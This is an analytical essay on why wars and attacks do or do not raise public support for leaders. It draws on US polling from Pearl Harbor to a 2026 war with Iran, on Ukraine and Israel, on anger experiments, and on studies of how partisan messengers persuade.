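Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose much less after Pearl Harbor than Bush's did in 2001, although both men faced a surprise attack that killed thousands of people on American soil. Roosevelt had less room to rise because he started at 72 percent, but that explains only part of the difference. He gained 12 of the 28 points available to him, or 43 percent, while Bush gained 35 of 49, or 71 percent. By the same measure, the elder Bush gained half of the available points when the Gulf War began.

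### Patriotism

As Mueller's phrase "rally round the flag" implies, people feel more attached to their country in a crisis, and they feel warmer towards the president because he stands for the country. Hetherington and Nelson trace this to the American constitution, which makes the president both head of state and head of the government, and therefore a party politician. Britain divides these jobs between the monarch and the prime minister. Americans grieve even for unpopular presidents who die in office, much as the British grieve for royalty.

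If this account is right, approval of the president should rise at once, among supporters of both parties, before anyone knows whether he has handled the crisis well. Approval of other national institutions should rise too. Most of this happened in 2001. Moore (2002), in *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone*, reports that approval of Congress rose from 42 to 84 percent. More surprisingly, the share of Americans satisfied with the way things were going in the country rose from about half to 61 percent just after the attacks, and to 70 percent by the end of the year. It is hard to see what they were satisfied with, other than their fellow citizens and the way the country had responded.

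The account also implies that prime ministers should get smaller rallies than presidents because they do not symbolize the nation, but American polls can't test this.

Brody objected that patriotism doesn't explain why some insults to the country produce a rally and others don't. In 1968 North Korea captured an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and President Johnson got no rally. In 1975 Cambodian forces captured the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship, and President Ford's approval rose 11 points. Hetherington and Nelson reply that Ford sent in the marines while Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity, so only Ford gave patriotic Americans something to rally behind. This is plausible for those two cases but doesn't fit the hostage crisis well. Carter sent no marines in 1979 either, and most of the hostages remained captive, yet his approval rose by at least 13 points.

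### The silence of the opposition

In Brody's explanation, nearly all the information in the first days of a crisis comes from the administration. Opposition politicians know little and don't want to look disloyal or be wrong, so they say nothing or offer cautious support. Reporters normally get their criticism of a president from these politicians, so they now have none to print. People who are used to hearing the president criticized every day notice that the criticism has stopped and conclude that he must be doing well.

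Zaller's model describes the same situation as a one-sided flow of messages, in which the opposition's followers get no cue to resist. On this view, a rally should occur only when opposition leaders hold back criticism, and it should shrink once they start to voice it. The public's patriotism and the merit of the president's actions should matter much less.

Hetherington and Nelson think politicians keep quiet because they can see that the public has already rallied, not the other way round. John Connally, who was running for the Republican nomination, criticised Carter the day after the hostage seizure. The public reaction was so hostile that he then called on people to rally behind the president. When Reagan invaded Grenada in 1983, leading Democrats in Congress accused him of "gunboat diplomacy" and retreated under similar pressure. Brody knew about both cases and interpreted them differently.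 Still, they show that some politicians spoke up before they knew what voters thought, and that voters didn't follow them.

The timing of the jump doesn't show whether the public reacted spontaneously or followed its leaders. Polls put Bush's approval at 84 to 86 percent within two or three days of the September 11 attacks, but by then leaders of both parties had already appeared together in support of him. The problem, as Zaller found in his own evidence, is that leaders anticipate what the public will accept, and in a crisis they have only hours to do so.

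Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism starts a rally and the opposition's behaviour decides how long it lasts. Brody moved some way towards this view. By 2001 he accepted that patriotism had helped to cause the rally over Kuwait in 1990, and he expected scholars to find both causes at work after September 11. Bush's approval in 2002 fits this combined explanation reasonably well. Leading Democrats still supported the war on terrorism but criticised him over energy, corporate scandals and the economy, and his approval slowly fell among Democratic voters while Republican voters continued to support him. News coverage also moved on to other subjects, which would have reduced his approval even without Democratic criticism.

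### Who changed their minds in 2001

Hetherington and Nelson compared Gallup's polls from about a month before the attacks with one from September 21.

| | August 2001 | September 21, 2001 | Gain | Share of those not approving who came over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 89 | 98 | 9 | 82% |
| Independents | 53 | 91 | 38 | 81% |
| Democrats | 28 | 84 | 56 | 78% |

The last column, calculated from their figures, divides each group's gain in approval by the share who had not approved in August. It assumes that hardly anyone stopped approving. Approval rose six times as many points among Democrats as among Republicans. But in each party, about four in five of the people who had not approved of Bush came to approve of him, so the parties differed mainly in how many such people they had. The Republican figure is shaky because it depends on the 11 percent of Republicans who had not approved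 in August, perhaps 30 or 40 people in a typical poll. Even so, the result would surprise anyone who thinks party loyalty filters everything people hear about a president.

The rally after September 11 may have been unusual. In *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, Baum studied the major American uses of force from 1953 to 1998 and argues that most rallies come from people who are close to the line between approval and disapproval. Committed opponents can think of reasons to keep disapproving. The president's own party has few people left to convert, since on average 81 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats approved of a president from their party over those years. That leaves independents and lukewarm supporters of the opposition. Baum therefore expects a president to gain more from a crisis when the economy is bad, because hard times push persuadable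 people into disapproval and a crisis can win them back. Carter in 1979, with high inflation and an approval rating near 30 percent, fits this prediction reasonably well.

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the rise in approval of George W. Bush extended well beyond people who had already been close to approving of him. By early October 2002, his approval among Democrats had dropped to 45 percent, still 17 points above its level before the attacks, while his approval among Republicans stood at 95 percent.

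### Anger and anxiety

Patriotism and the opposition's silence explain little about what people think and feel after an attack. According to *Threat, Politics, and Attitudes*, most earlier psychological models attribute rallies to anxiety. On this account, frightened people turn to a strong leader because they want to feel safe. If that were right, the events that frightened people most would raise a president's approval most.

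Alan Lambert, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, suspected that anger, rather than anxiety, was responsible. The two emotions usually occur together, but they should have different effects. Angry people want to punish someone and will take risks to do it, while anxious people avoid risks, including those of war.

Lambert and his students began testing this in 2003, according to WashU's *Anger drives support for wartime presidents*. They first measured what 136 college students thought of President Bush, military policies, patriotic symbols and conservative causes. In the early experiments, a randomly chosen half of the participants watched eight minutes of a CNN documentary about the September 11 attacks, while the other half solved anagrams. Everyone then reported their mood and rated a list of politicians and issues. Students who had seen the film were much angrier, and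 most of them thought better of Bush and his military policies, including many who had disliked both. When the researchers separated anger from anxiety, they found that support for the president rose with anger and fell somewhat with anxiety.

A film about September 11 evokes much besides anger, so the follow-up experiments matter more. In one, participants wrote about their own memories of the attacks. In another, they recalled anything that still made them angry, such as broken romances, lost jobs and fights with sports coaches. Support for military action still rose, and the team found the same pattern when they replaced Bush with an invented hawkish politician. These last results are good evidence that anger itself has an effect, because recalling a failed romance doesn't evoke patriotism, and no opposition leader had fallen silent. The evidence on anxiety is weaker because it depends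 partly on statistically separating anxiety from anger, which people felt at the same time.

Students who had watched the film were no more conservative about abortion or prayer in schools. Eadeh and Lambert (2025), in *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*, found a similarly narrow effect in three larger experiments with 2,395 participants in all. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes the set-ups. In one, people read either a news story about a terrorist attack or a scientific article about food intolerance, and then rated a politician who favoured military or diplomatic measures against terrorism. In another, they wrote about what angered them about terrorism, what frightened them about it, or an irrelevant topic. Anger was the main emotion behind the shifts, and it raised support for aggressive policies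 against Islamists but did not change opinions on abortion or big business. Eadeh had earlier found that anger can also help the left when the threat concerns something like health care or the environment, where people see liberals as more capable.

Fear may still affect support for policies, though in a different way. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* reviews research that links anger to support for retaliation and other risky measures, and fear to support for precautions such as ethnic profiling or deporting immigrants.

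The experiments show how a few minutes of induced anger change answers given shortly afterwards, but a president needs the feeling to last. They also don't explain how broadly support spread in 2001. Moore reports that after the attacks, trust in the federal government's handling of international problems rose by 15 points, and trust in its handling of domestic problems rose by 17. Anger that affected only people's views of policies about terrorists wouldn't have raised trust on domestic problems. Patriotism, or the sudden absence of criticism, explains that rise more easily.

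### Rallies outside the famous cases

Nearly all of these theories came from a few American crises, chosen because approval rose. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, counts only three conflicts from the Second World War onwards that brought clear double-digit gains in net approval (the share approving minus the share disapproving).

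Godefroidt's meta-analysis of quantitative research on terrorism and political attitudes from 1985 to 2020 covers 326 studies from about 30 countries, with more than 400,000 respondents. She converted each of 1,733 results into a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and combined them with a model that accounts for similarities among results from the same manuscript. Terrorism was associated with more hostility to outsiders (0.126), more conservative views (0.131) and more support for the nation and its leaders (0.090).

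Those numbers are small in one sense, since a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than one percent of the variation between people. But suppose that half the respondents have lived through an attack and half of all respondents trust the government. A correlation of 0.09 then means that 54.5 percent of those who lived through the attack trust the government, compared with 45.5 percent of the rest. That nine-point gap is not far short of the 12 or 13 points in approval that presidents gained from Pearl Harbor and the hostage crisis.

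Effects varied widely around this average. They were larger in studies of Islamist violence, in studies from the United States or Israel, and in surveys taken at a single moment, which are the least able to show cause. Godefroidt concludes that the rally result seems to come largely from Americans rallying to Bush after September 11. Hardly anyone has studied attacks by non-Muslims or attacks outside the West. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) similarly conclude in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* that much of the European evidence for rallies came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris.

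In disputes between states, by contrast, Seo and Horiuchi (2022) found that approval of leaders fell on average, though less in some circumstances than in others. Their paper, *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, covers 34,118 responses, 46 disputes and 27 countries. It uses surveys that happened to be under way when a dispute broke out. Because the timing was coincidental, people who answered just before the dispute should resemble those who answered just after, and any gap in their approval of the leader is probably due to the dispute. This design is much better than comparing polls from before and after a famous crisis, and it includes little-known disputes. But a militarised dispute can be anything from a threat or a show of force to an actual clash, and leaders bring many of them on themselves, so the result is weak evidence about a country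 that has just come under attack. It does suggest that the lack of an American rally in the 2026 war with Iran, which Ramsay and Gallagher document, was less unusual than it seemed.

Ukraine is the clearest recent case of a rally in an invaded country. In surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, fewer than four in ten Ukrainians trusted President Zelensky shortly before Russia's full-scale attack in February 2022, and 90 percent did in May 2022. Trust declined more slowly than it had for George W. Bush, to 77 percent in December 2023, and then fell to 52 percent by December 2024. It rose by about ten points in February and early March 2025, while President Trump was publicly attacking Zelensky, and reached 74 percent in May. By the end of July it had fallen to 58 percent, amid protests over a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies.

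The invasion itself seems to have been enough to start this rally, but it is harder to say what sustained it. Russian attacks continued throughout, which gave people reason to stay patriotic and angry. The main television channels also broadcast a joint, government-backed news programme, and martial law ruled out elections, leaving the opposition little room to campaign. The institute's wartime polls could not reach people in occupied areas, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise the president to a stranger on the telephone. The later changes are easier to interpret, because people who felt unable to criticise Zelensky are unlikely to have withdrawn their trust over a domestic law.

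### Approving of the leader and supporting a policy

Gallup asks how the president is handling his job, without mentioning any measure he has taken. Seo and Horiuchi also studied approval of leaders, and the Ukrainian question is about trust in a person. Most of what scholars know about rallies is therefore about leaders. Only the anger experiments measured support for particular policies as well as for a politician, and among those policies, only the ones aimed at the threat gained support.

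Polling during the September 11 rally found a similar limit. In March 2001, 30 percent of Americans said they trusted the government to do what was right always or most of the time, and two weeks after the attacks 64 percent did. In January 2002, ABC News asked two versions of the question, which Hetherington and Nelson compare. When the question mentioned national security and the war on terrorism, 69 percent gave a trusting answer, but only 38 percent did when it mentioned the economy, health care, Social Security and education. By then, people's trust in the government on security evidently no longer extended to domestic policy. Party loyalties had not shifted either, as 32 percent of Americans called themselves Republicans both before and after the attacks.

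Wider AI autonomy in weapons would fall on the favourable side of that line, as a matter of national security. A rally would also help it indirectly, by reducing the number of people who dislike the president. Berinsky's work on Iraq suggests that people can reject a policy simply because a president they dislike wants it. The share of Democrats who did not approve of Bush fell from 72 percent in August 2001 to 16 percent six weeks later, then rose to 55 percent a year after that. A president who announced wider autonomy in the first weeks after an attack would face far fewer people inclined to oppose it because they disliked him.

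How an attack would change people's views of autonomous weapons is less certain, because it would leave many people both angry and anxious. Anger should increase support among people who see the weapons as a way of hitting back, but anxiety may reduce it among those who see them as a dangerous gamble.

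## Why some wars bring no rally

Presidents use force far more often than they get a rally. Early studies estimated that a crisis or other dramatic event abroad raised approval by five to seven points on average, but the researchers chose the events themselves and tended to choose famous ones. Murray's (2017) review of the field, *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, describes how this average shrank once scholars used complete lists of events.

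### The average use of force

Lian and Oneal (1993) examined every major US military deployment from 1950 to 1984 that did not involve combat. On average, the president's approval did not change, and even well-publicised deployments in a crisis raised it by only two or three points. Because they excluded combat, their results may understate the effect of a war. But Oneal and Bryan (1995) found an average gain of just 1.4 points across 41 crises, some of which did involve combat.

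*Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) covered all 193 militarised disputes involving the United States between 1933 and 1992. The average rally was again too small to distinguish from chance. Disputes that arose during a crisis produced larger rallies, of about 3.5 points, provided the country was not already at war. Murray quotes the paper's conclusion that a president cannot expect more than five points even in the most favourable circumstances.

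Choosing famous cases inflates the average change in approval. Suppose a country uses force 40 times. Approval rises by eight points after ten of these actions, falls by eight after another ten and does not change after the remaining twenty, so the true average is zero. A scholar working from memory might recall all ten rises, five of the cases with no change and two of the falls. The average for those 17 cases is a gain of nearly four points.

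Publicity also affects rallies independently, since people can't rally over an event they haven't heard about. Baker and Oneal found larger rallies when *The New York Times* gave a dispute a prominent headline. The famous cases may therefore be a fair guide to crises that dominate the news, but they are a poor guide to how much support a president gains from a less publicized move, such as sending an aircraft carrier to a region.

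Full-scale wars are the exception. Baker and Oneal found a sizeable rally whenever a president led the country into one, but such wars made up only 2 percent of their disputes, about four of the 193. Morris counts three conflicts as clear rallies: the Second World War (a gain of 19 points in net approval), the Gulf War (29) and the 2003 invasion of Iraq (17). He does not count Korea or Vietnam. Even before 2026, then, the rule that wars bring rallies rested on a handful of cases, some of which qualified only if the rise didn't have to be very large.

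### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched a full-scale attack on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump's approval was 41 percent just before the attack, 39 percent on April 7, when the two sides announced a ceasefire, and about 36 percent in mid-August. These figures come from the *New York Times* average, which Ramsay and Gallagher use in their review of the polls for the University of Maryland.

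The war may have lowered his approval less than those figures suggest. He started his term at 50 percent in January 2025 and lost about 0.7 points a month before the attack, then about 0.9 points a month from the attack to mid-August. Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026) argues that the war sped up the decline, which is possible, but tariffs and the violence of his immigration enforcement were also reducing his support. The averages do rule out a rally of any size.

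A flat approval rating could still hide a rally among people who backed the war but disliked Trump for other reasons. Ramsay and Gallagher looked for one in polls that asked about the war itself. Support was highest in a Fox News poll from the first weekend, which found the public evenly split. Other polls from roughly the first nine days put support between 40 and 44 percent, and later ones mostly found it in the thirties. Part of that fall reflects differences in question wording, because people supported "military action" more than "war". But Ipsos recorded a drop from 38 to 35 percent in the second half of March, and YouGov recorded one from 34 to 31 percent in April. Either drop could be due to chance, though it is less likely that both were.

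Little else in the polls looked like a rally. One of the administration's best results came when people were asked whether the killing of Khamenei and more than 40 other Iranian leaders was justified, and only 48 percent said yes, against 43 percent who said no.

In the first days of the war, 61 percent of respondents told Fox News that Iran posed a real threat to national security. But a week in, 59 percent of registered voters told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and Brookings reports that only 25 percent accepted the administration's claim that it had. If the Fox and Quinnipiac samples are comparable, at least one person in five saw a real threat but not an imminent one. Leaders who argue that a war is necessary have to persuade these people that the threat is urgent, and describing the danger more vividly will not do that, because they already believe in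 it.

Opinion on whether the United States had exhausted diplomacy was less settled than some accounts suggest. Ramsay and Gallagher say in their abstract that majorities thought it had not. But in the CNN poll they rely on, 39 percent, short of a majority, said that the government had not tried hard enough. Only 27 percent said that it had, and a third were unsure.

Public opinion was clearer on whether Trump needed approval from Congress. CNN found 62 percent in favour of requiring it for further military action, with 23 percent opposed. Quinnipiac found that 59 percent thought he should have asked for it before starting. Support was lower, at 51 percent, for a war powers resolution that would have restricted further strikes and withdrawn troops from the region. The longer question explained what the resolution would do, and some people who wanted Congress to have a say may not have wanted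 to stop a war halfway.

Ramsay and Gallagher give party figures mainly for late March and April, when the division was already wide.

| Share who agreed, in percent | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war will go on for an extended period (late March) | 89 | 70 | 40 |
| End US involvement quickly, even without achieving every goal (late March) | 91 | 74 | 40 |
| The war has made the United States worse off (early April) | 79 | 60 | 21 |
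| Opposed to the war (mid-April) | 89 | 66 | 20 |
| Starting the war was the wrong decision (late April) | 80 | 51 | 25 |

Republicans supported the war, but in mid-April 54 percent of them wanted a deal to end it as quickly as possible. A rally normally depends on independents, and most of them had turned against the war within weeks.

Many commentators blamed the price of petrol, which rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, but it explains the missing rally poorly. In a CNN poll that ended on March 1, the second day of the war, 60 percent already disapproved of the decision to attack. Lindsay, in *Trump Says He’s Not Watching the Clock on Iran—but Voters Are*, may well be right to attribute Trump's losses among his own supporters more to the war's economic effects than to the war itself.

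### Opinion since the summer

Opposition grew as the war continued, with pauses for negotiation and renewed strikes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in late July, one in three Americans supported the war, and 69 percent, including four in ten Republicans, said that Trump had not clearly explained its goals (Xinhua, *Only 1 in 3 Americans supports war against Iran*, 2026). Around the beginning of October, 65 percent disapproved of his handling of the military action and 33 percent approved (Hartig, *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular*, Pew Research Center, 2026).

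The most recent polls differ, and question wording probably explains much of the gap. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) compares three from November. The Reagan National Defense Survey was the only one whose question neither named President Trump nor used the word "war", and it found that 45 percent approved of "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year" and 50 percent disapproved. Reuters/Ipsos asked about President Trump's handling of Iran, and 26 percent approved. Economist/YouGov asked whether going to war had been the right decision, and 25 percent said yes.

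Approval also fell in the Reagan survey, from 54 percent in June. Among Republicans it dropped from 81 to 72 percent, and only 25 percent of Democrats approved in November. The parties were closer on whether Congress should act. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent of Americans and 51 percent of Republicans wanted legislation to end the conflict.

Some people who disapprove of a war would evidently still accept more force within it. In the Reagan survey, 55 percent supported expanding air and naval operations against Iran without ground troops. Supporters included 34 percent of those who disapproved of the military action so far, and these disapprovers account for about 17 of the 55 points. The promise of no ground troops surely helped, and in an AP-NORC poll in March, 59 percent had said that the action had gone too far. Still, a leader who had failed to win public support for a war might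 find a majority for a particular way of fighting it, especially one that kept American soldiers out of danger.

### Democratic leaders and Democratic voters

Ramsay and Gallagher found that leading Democrats took few positions of their own on the war, although the elite-cue account would make opposition leaders the most obvious explanation for the missing rally. Democrats called for a vote in Congress, which most people wanted anyway, but said little about how they would deal with Iran themselves. They offered no plan for a lasting ceasefire or steps to reduce tension.

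In an April poll of registered voters, 80 percent of Democrats called the war the wrong decision, but only 65 percent trusted their party more than Trump and the Republicans to handle Iran. At least 15 percent of Democrats therefore thought the war was wrong but did not trust their party more to handle Iran. Among all voters, 36 percent trusted the Republicans more, 33 percent the Democrats and 24 percent neither. By late August the Democrats had a slight lead, according to Navigator Research's *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (2026), but by then opinion on the war had been negative for six months.

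Democratic voters still had cues. Brookings describes the party as nearly unanimous against the war, and its politicians attacked the rising prices and the administration's changing reasons. After 60 days they began forcing votes under the War Powers Resolution, and one passed the House by 215 to 208 with the help of four Republicans. Voters could tell from this that the party opposed the war, even without a detailed peace plan. If Berinsky is right that people can take a cue from a president they dislike, they may not have needed cues from their own party at all.

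The early polls count against one version of the theory, in which the public waits for opposition leaders to make a case and then adopts it. They fit much better with people reacting directly to Trump or judging the attack for themselves. Republican voters behaved more as the theory predicts. Most stayed with the president even though Tucker Carlson and others in Trump's movement condemned the war as a betrayal of the movement's principles.

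### Israel after October 7

Israel in 2023, unlike the United States in 2026, had been attacked on its own soil. On October 7, Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In a poll for the newspaper *Maariv* less than two weeks later, 65 percent of Israelis supported a large ground offensive in Gaza, and 80 percent said the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, should publicly accept responsibility for the failures that had allowed the attack.

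Most Israelis supported the war but not Netanyahu. In late December, the Israel Democracy Institute found that 56 percent of Israelis thought continuing the offensive was the best way to recover the hostages, while only 15 percent wanted Netanyahu to remain in office after the war. The following spring, the Pew Research Center found that 39 percent considered the military response about right and another 34 percent thought it had not gone far enough.

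Netanyahu entered the crisis badly weakened by months of protest against his plan to limit the power of the courts. The opposition then did much of what Brody thought would produce a rally. Benny Gantz, a former army chief and one of Netanyahu's main rivals, brought his party into an emergency government within a week. Polls soon showed Gantz well ahead of Netanyahu as the preferred prime minister, so the show of unity seems to have helped Gantz more than Netanyahu.

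The most likely reason is that people blame the leader for the attack. When Hamas attacked in October 2023, Netanyahu had led Israel for most of the previous fourteen years and had presented himself as the guarantor of its security. George W. Bush had been president for less than eight months in September 2001, and at first few Americans held him responsible. Patriotism and anger can raise support for retaliation without raising support for a leader whom people blame.

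Support for the fighting didn't last either. By mid-2025, polls regularly found that most Israelis wanted a deal to end the war in return for the remaining hostages.

### Testing the explanations

Scholars have offered several reasons why a war might not produce a rally, and six cases allow a limited comparison of these reasons. The ratings measure approval of the American presidents and trust in Zelensky.

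| Case | Who attacked | Government prepared the public | Opposition leaders | Rating before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | United States, after Iraq invaded Kuwait | For months | Mostly opposed until it began | 64 | Up 18 |
| September 11, 2001 | Al-Qaeda | No | Supportive | 51 | Up 35 |
| Iraq, 2003 | United States | For six months | Split | 58 | Up 13 |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | Little | Supportive | Under 40 | Up more than 50 |
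| Israel, 2023 | Hamas | No | A main rival joined the government | Low | No rally |
| Iran, 2026 | United States and Israel | No | Critical, with few alternatives | 41 | Down 2 |

The cases don't support a rule that leaders gain a rally when their country is attacked but not when it attacks first. Netanyahu got no rally after an attack, and both Bushes gained from wars in which the United States struck first. Baker and Oneal found larger rallies when the United States had started the dispute and was trying to change the status quo. Murray cites other work in which presidents gained more when they presented force as defensive or as a way to restrain an aggressor, so how a war looks to the public may matter more than who fired first.

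Public support for a war itself, as opposed to its leader, has tended to follow either an attack or a long campaign of persuasion. The American, Ukrainian and Israeli publics wanted to fight after being attacked, and Americans supported the wars of 1991 and 2003 after long campaigns of persuasion. The Iran war followed neither. Hurley, in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, thinks the missing preparation was decisive. George H. W. Bush spent months building a coalition and pursuing diplomacy, and George W. Bush argued for the invasion of Iraq for half a year. The Trump administration did none of this and then announced five aims at once, from destroying Iran's missiles to encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government.

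Preparation may get too much credit here, though. A president who spends six months making his case also learns whether people accept it, and he can drop the idea if they don't. Wars that begin after a long public campaign for them are therefore likely to be ones the public was willing to support. Hurley notes that more Americans opposed than supported a war with Iran before it began, and no case shows whether six months of speeches would have changed that.

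The book *Rally Round the Flag* argues more narrowly that American rallies have arisen only when most people thought force was necessary to defend or restore the nation's honour, usually after a humiliation. The lack of an American rally over Iran in 2026 fits this theory, since nothing comparable to the hostage crisis or September 11 had just happened. Israel fits less easily, although the theory was built for American presidents. Few countries have felt a sharper humiliation than Israel did on October 7, yet its leader gained no support.

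The opposition's conduct explains less than Brody's theory suggests. Baker and Oneal did find rallies more likely when both parties supported the president, and they studied far more cases than the table includes. But Netanyahu got no rally despite Gantz's cooperation, and the elder Bush had a large one days after most Democrats in Congress had voted against his war. Support from opponents may make a rally more likely without being necessary or sufficient for one.

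Prior distrust of the leader cannot fully explain why some wars bring no rally, because Zelensky's rally began when trust in him was low. Distrust may matter more when people suspect the leader's motives. Murray describes Colaresi's (2007) argument that the public is slower to rally if a president has a personal reason to want a crisis, such as falling popularity or an approaching election. Trump had both. Baum would expect an unpopular president to gain more, since he has more people to win back, but the Iran war seems to contradict this.

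It is a failure only if many of those people were close to changing their minds. CNN asked in the first two days how far Americans trusted Trump to make the right decisions about using force in Iran. Fifty-nine percent had little or no trust in him, with 16 percent answering "not much" and 43 percent "not at all". On Baum's reasoning, only the first group could have been won over easily. Three weeks later, AP-NORC pollsters asked separately about Trump's decisions on nuclear weapons, on military force abroad and on relations with adversaries. The answers differed by no more than a point or two, which suggests that the distrust was general and that people were rating Trump himself each time.

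Party polarization could produce the same pattern. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick tested whether foreign threats bring Americans together, using speeches in Congress, polls on how partisans feel about each other, and an experiment that emphasised a threat from China. The threats did little to reduce the partisan divide, and she concluded that reactions to them depend on the political climate at home. Baum found that between 1953 and 1998, an average of 38 percent of Democrats approved of Republican presidents even when Democrats controlled part of Congress, but Trump began the Iran war with almost no Democratic approval.

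It is impossible to tell from these cases how much polarization, distrust of Trump in particular, and the lack of an attack each contributed to the missing rally, because the only recent American war on this scale involved all three. Most of the Democrats who had not approved of Bush came to approve of him after September 11, so a large enough shock can overcome a partisan divide. Whether it still would is unknown, since no foreign enemy has attacked the United States on that scale since the parties moved so far apart. If one did, Israel's experience suggests that Americans might back severe measures against the attacker even if they never came to support the president who ordered them.

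## Which messengers persuade, and how long their account of a war lasts

A leader whom much of the country distrusts can still win support for a measure if other people vouch for it. In August 2006 Senator Joseph Lieberman, the Democrats' candidate for vice president in 2000, lost his party's primary in Connecticut, apparently in large part because he supported President Bush's war in Iraq. His support was useful to Bush and dangerous to Lieberman because nobody could attribute it to party loyalty. *Shot by the Messenger* (Baum and Groeling 2008) begins with his defeat and then tests how much more persuasive statements are when they go against the speaker's party than when they follow the party line.

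### Why a costly message counts for more

Politicians want their party to win elections, so voters expect them to praise their own side and attack the other. Baum and Groeling call such statements "cheap talk". Listeners have more reason to think politicians believe what they say when it damages their own party or helps its rivals.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why. Suppose a voter thinks there is an even chance that a new military policy is sound. A senator from the president's party would praise a sound policy 90 percent of the time, but out of loyalty would also praise an unsound one 70 percent of the time. After hearing the senator's praise, the voter should conclude:

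P(sound | praise) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

The praise adds only six percentage points to the voter's confidence that the policy is sound. Criticism from the same senator would lower that confidence to 0.25. For an opposition senator with the opposite habits, criticism lowers it only to 0.44, while praise raises it to 0.75. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any speaker who usually takes the same side.

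Voters also find politicians from their own party more believable. When Bush was president, a Democrat who praised him was therefore doubly credible to Democratic voters, and a Republican who criticised him was doubly credible to Republican ones.

To test this, Baum and Groeling showed 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, an edited news video about domestic spying and a web story about the Iraq war. They randomly varied whether the members of Congress in the reports were Democrats or Republicans, whether they praised or criticised Bush, and whether the reports were labelled CNN or Fox News. The students then said whether they approved of Bush's handling of national security. The table gives the main differences in percentage points.

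| Messages compared | Students | Disapproval | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats praise Bush, rather than criticise him | Democrats | −16 | +9 |
| Republicans praise Bush, rather than criticise him | Republicans | −22 | +20 |
| Republicans praise Bush, rather than criticise him | Democrats | −6 | +3 |
| Praise comes from Democrats, rather than Republicans | Democrats | −7 | +4 |
| Criticism comes from Republicans, rather than Democrats | Republicans | +12 | −10 |
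| Democrats praise Bush, rather than Republicans criticising him | Independents | −14 | +8 |

Independents provide the best evidence of how much it matters when speakers go against their own party, because they belong to neither speaker's party. Their disapproval of Bush differed by 14 points between those who got praise of him from Democrats and those who got criticism of him from Republicans. When Republicans praised him and Democrats criticised him, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

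Every group received a message, so the figures show the difference between the effects of praise and criticism, not the effect of either alone. Democratic praise for Bush was so scarce that the researchers had to attribute a Republican senator's remarks to a Democrat. Politicians avoid messages that go against their political interests, so these messages are rare and have few chances to influence anyone.

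The same logic applied to news outlets. Students had a 47 percent chance of disapproving of Bush's record after seeing praise for him on a network they considered liberal, and a 77 percent chance after seeing criticism on one they considered conservative. When each network carried the message students expected from it, they were seven points less likely to disapprove after criticism than after praise, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

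Baum and Groeling looked for the same pattern in a national poll from June 2005. After adjusting for other differences between viewers, they estimated that 52 percent of Democrats who relied on CNN thought the war was going well, compared with 24 percent of those who relied on Fox, although Fox covered the war more favourably. Among Republicans, the figures were 57 percent for CNN viewers and 81 percent for Fox viewers. Fox's Democratic viewers were, if anything, more conservative than CNN's, so their pessimism suggests that they discounted what they heard, but the poll included only 46 of them.

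### The same message from different experts

By 2006 most Americans had a settled opinion of Bush and his war. Guisinger and Saunders (2017), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, asked whether the messenger's party matters as much on questions people have thought about less. In 2012 they put nine foreign policy questions to about 2,000 Americans. For each question, a control group read only a neutral description. Other groups also read a view that many experts held, worded the same way each time but attributed to experts with no stated party, to Democratic experts or to Republican ones.

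In the table, the number before each slash is for Democrats and the number after it is for Republicans. The first column of figures gives the percentage who already agreed with the experts, and the other columns give the change in percentage points.

| Experts' view | Agreed already | Experts with no party | Own party's experts | Other party's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate over China's currency policy | 13 / 8 | +23 / +16 | +16 / +20 | +12 / +18 |
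| Use the World Trade Organization's dispute system more | 19 / 13 | +16 / +23 | +20 / +34 | +4 / +23 |
| Join the International Criminal Court | 8 / 36 | +12 / +27 | +13 / +27 | +4 / +17 |
| Intervene in Syria | 13 / 20 | +9 / +1 | +5 / +7 | +1 / +2 |
| Shift the military's focus to China | 38 / 56 | +7 / +9 | +9 / +5 | −1 / −6 |
| Accept rulings from an investment tribunal | 43 / 17 | +11 / +4 | +6 / +8 | −4 / +1 |
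| Reduce the military's dependence on fossil fuels | 78 / 52 | +4 / +6 | +2 / +3 | +4 / −1 |
| Set up a cap-and-trade system for emissions | 58 / 18 | +1 / 0 | 0 / +11 | −11 / 0 |
| Don't bomb Iran's nuclear programme | 60 / 22 | +3 / +5 | +2 / +6 | +7 / +3 |

On the currency question, few people in either party agreed with the experts at first, and every kind of expert moved opinion in both parties by at least 12 points. On cap and trade and on Iran, where the parties began about 40 points apart, nonpartisan experts persuaded hardly anyone. Guisinger and Saunders conclude that information persuades people when many do not yet accept the experts' view and the parties have not divided over it. Once the parties have divided, people listen mainly to their own side.

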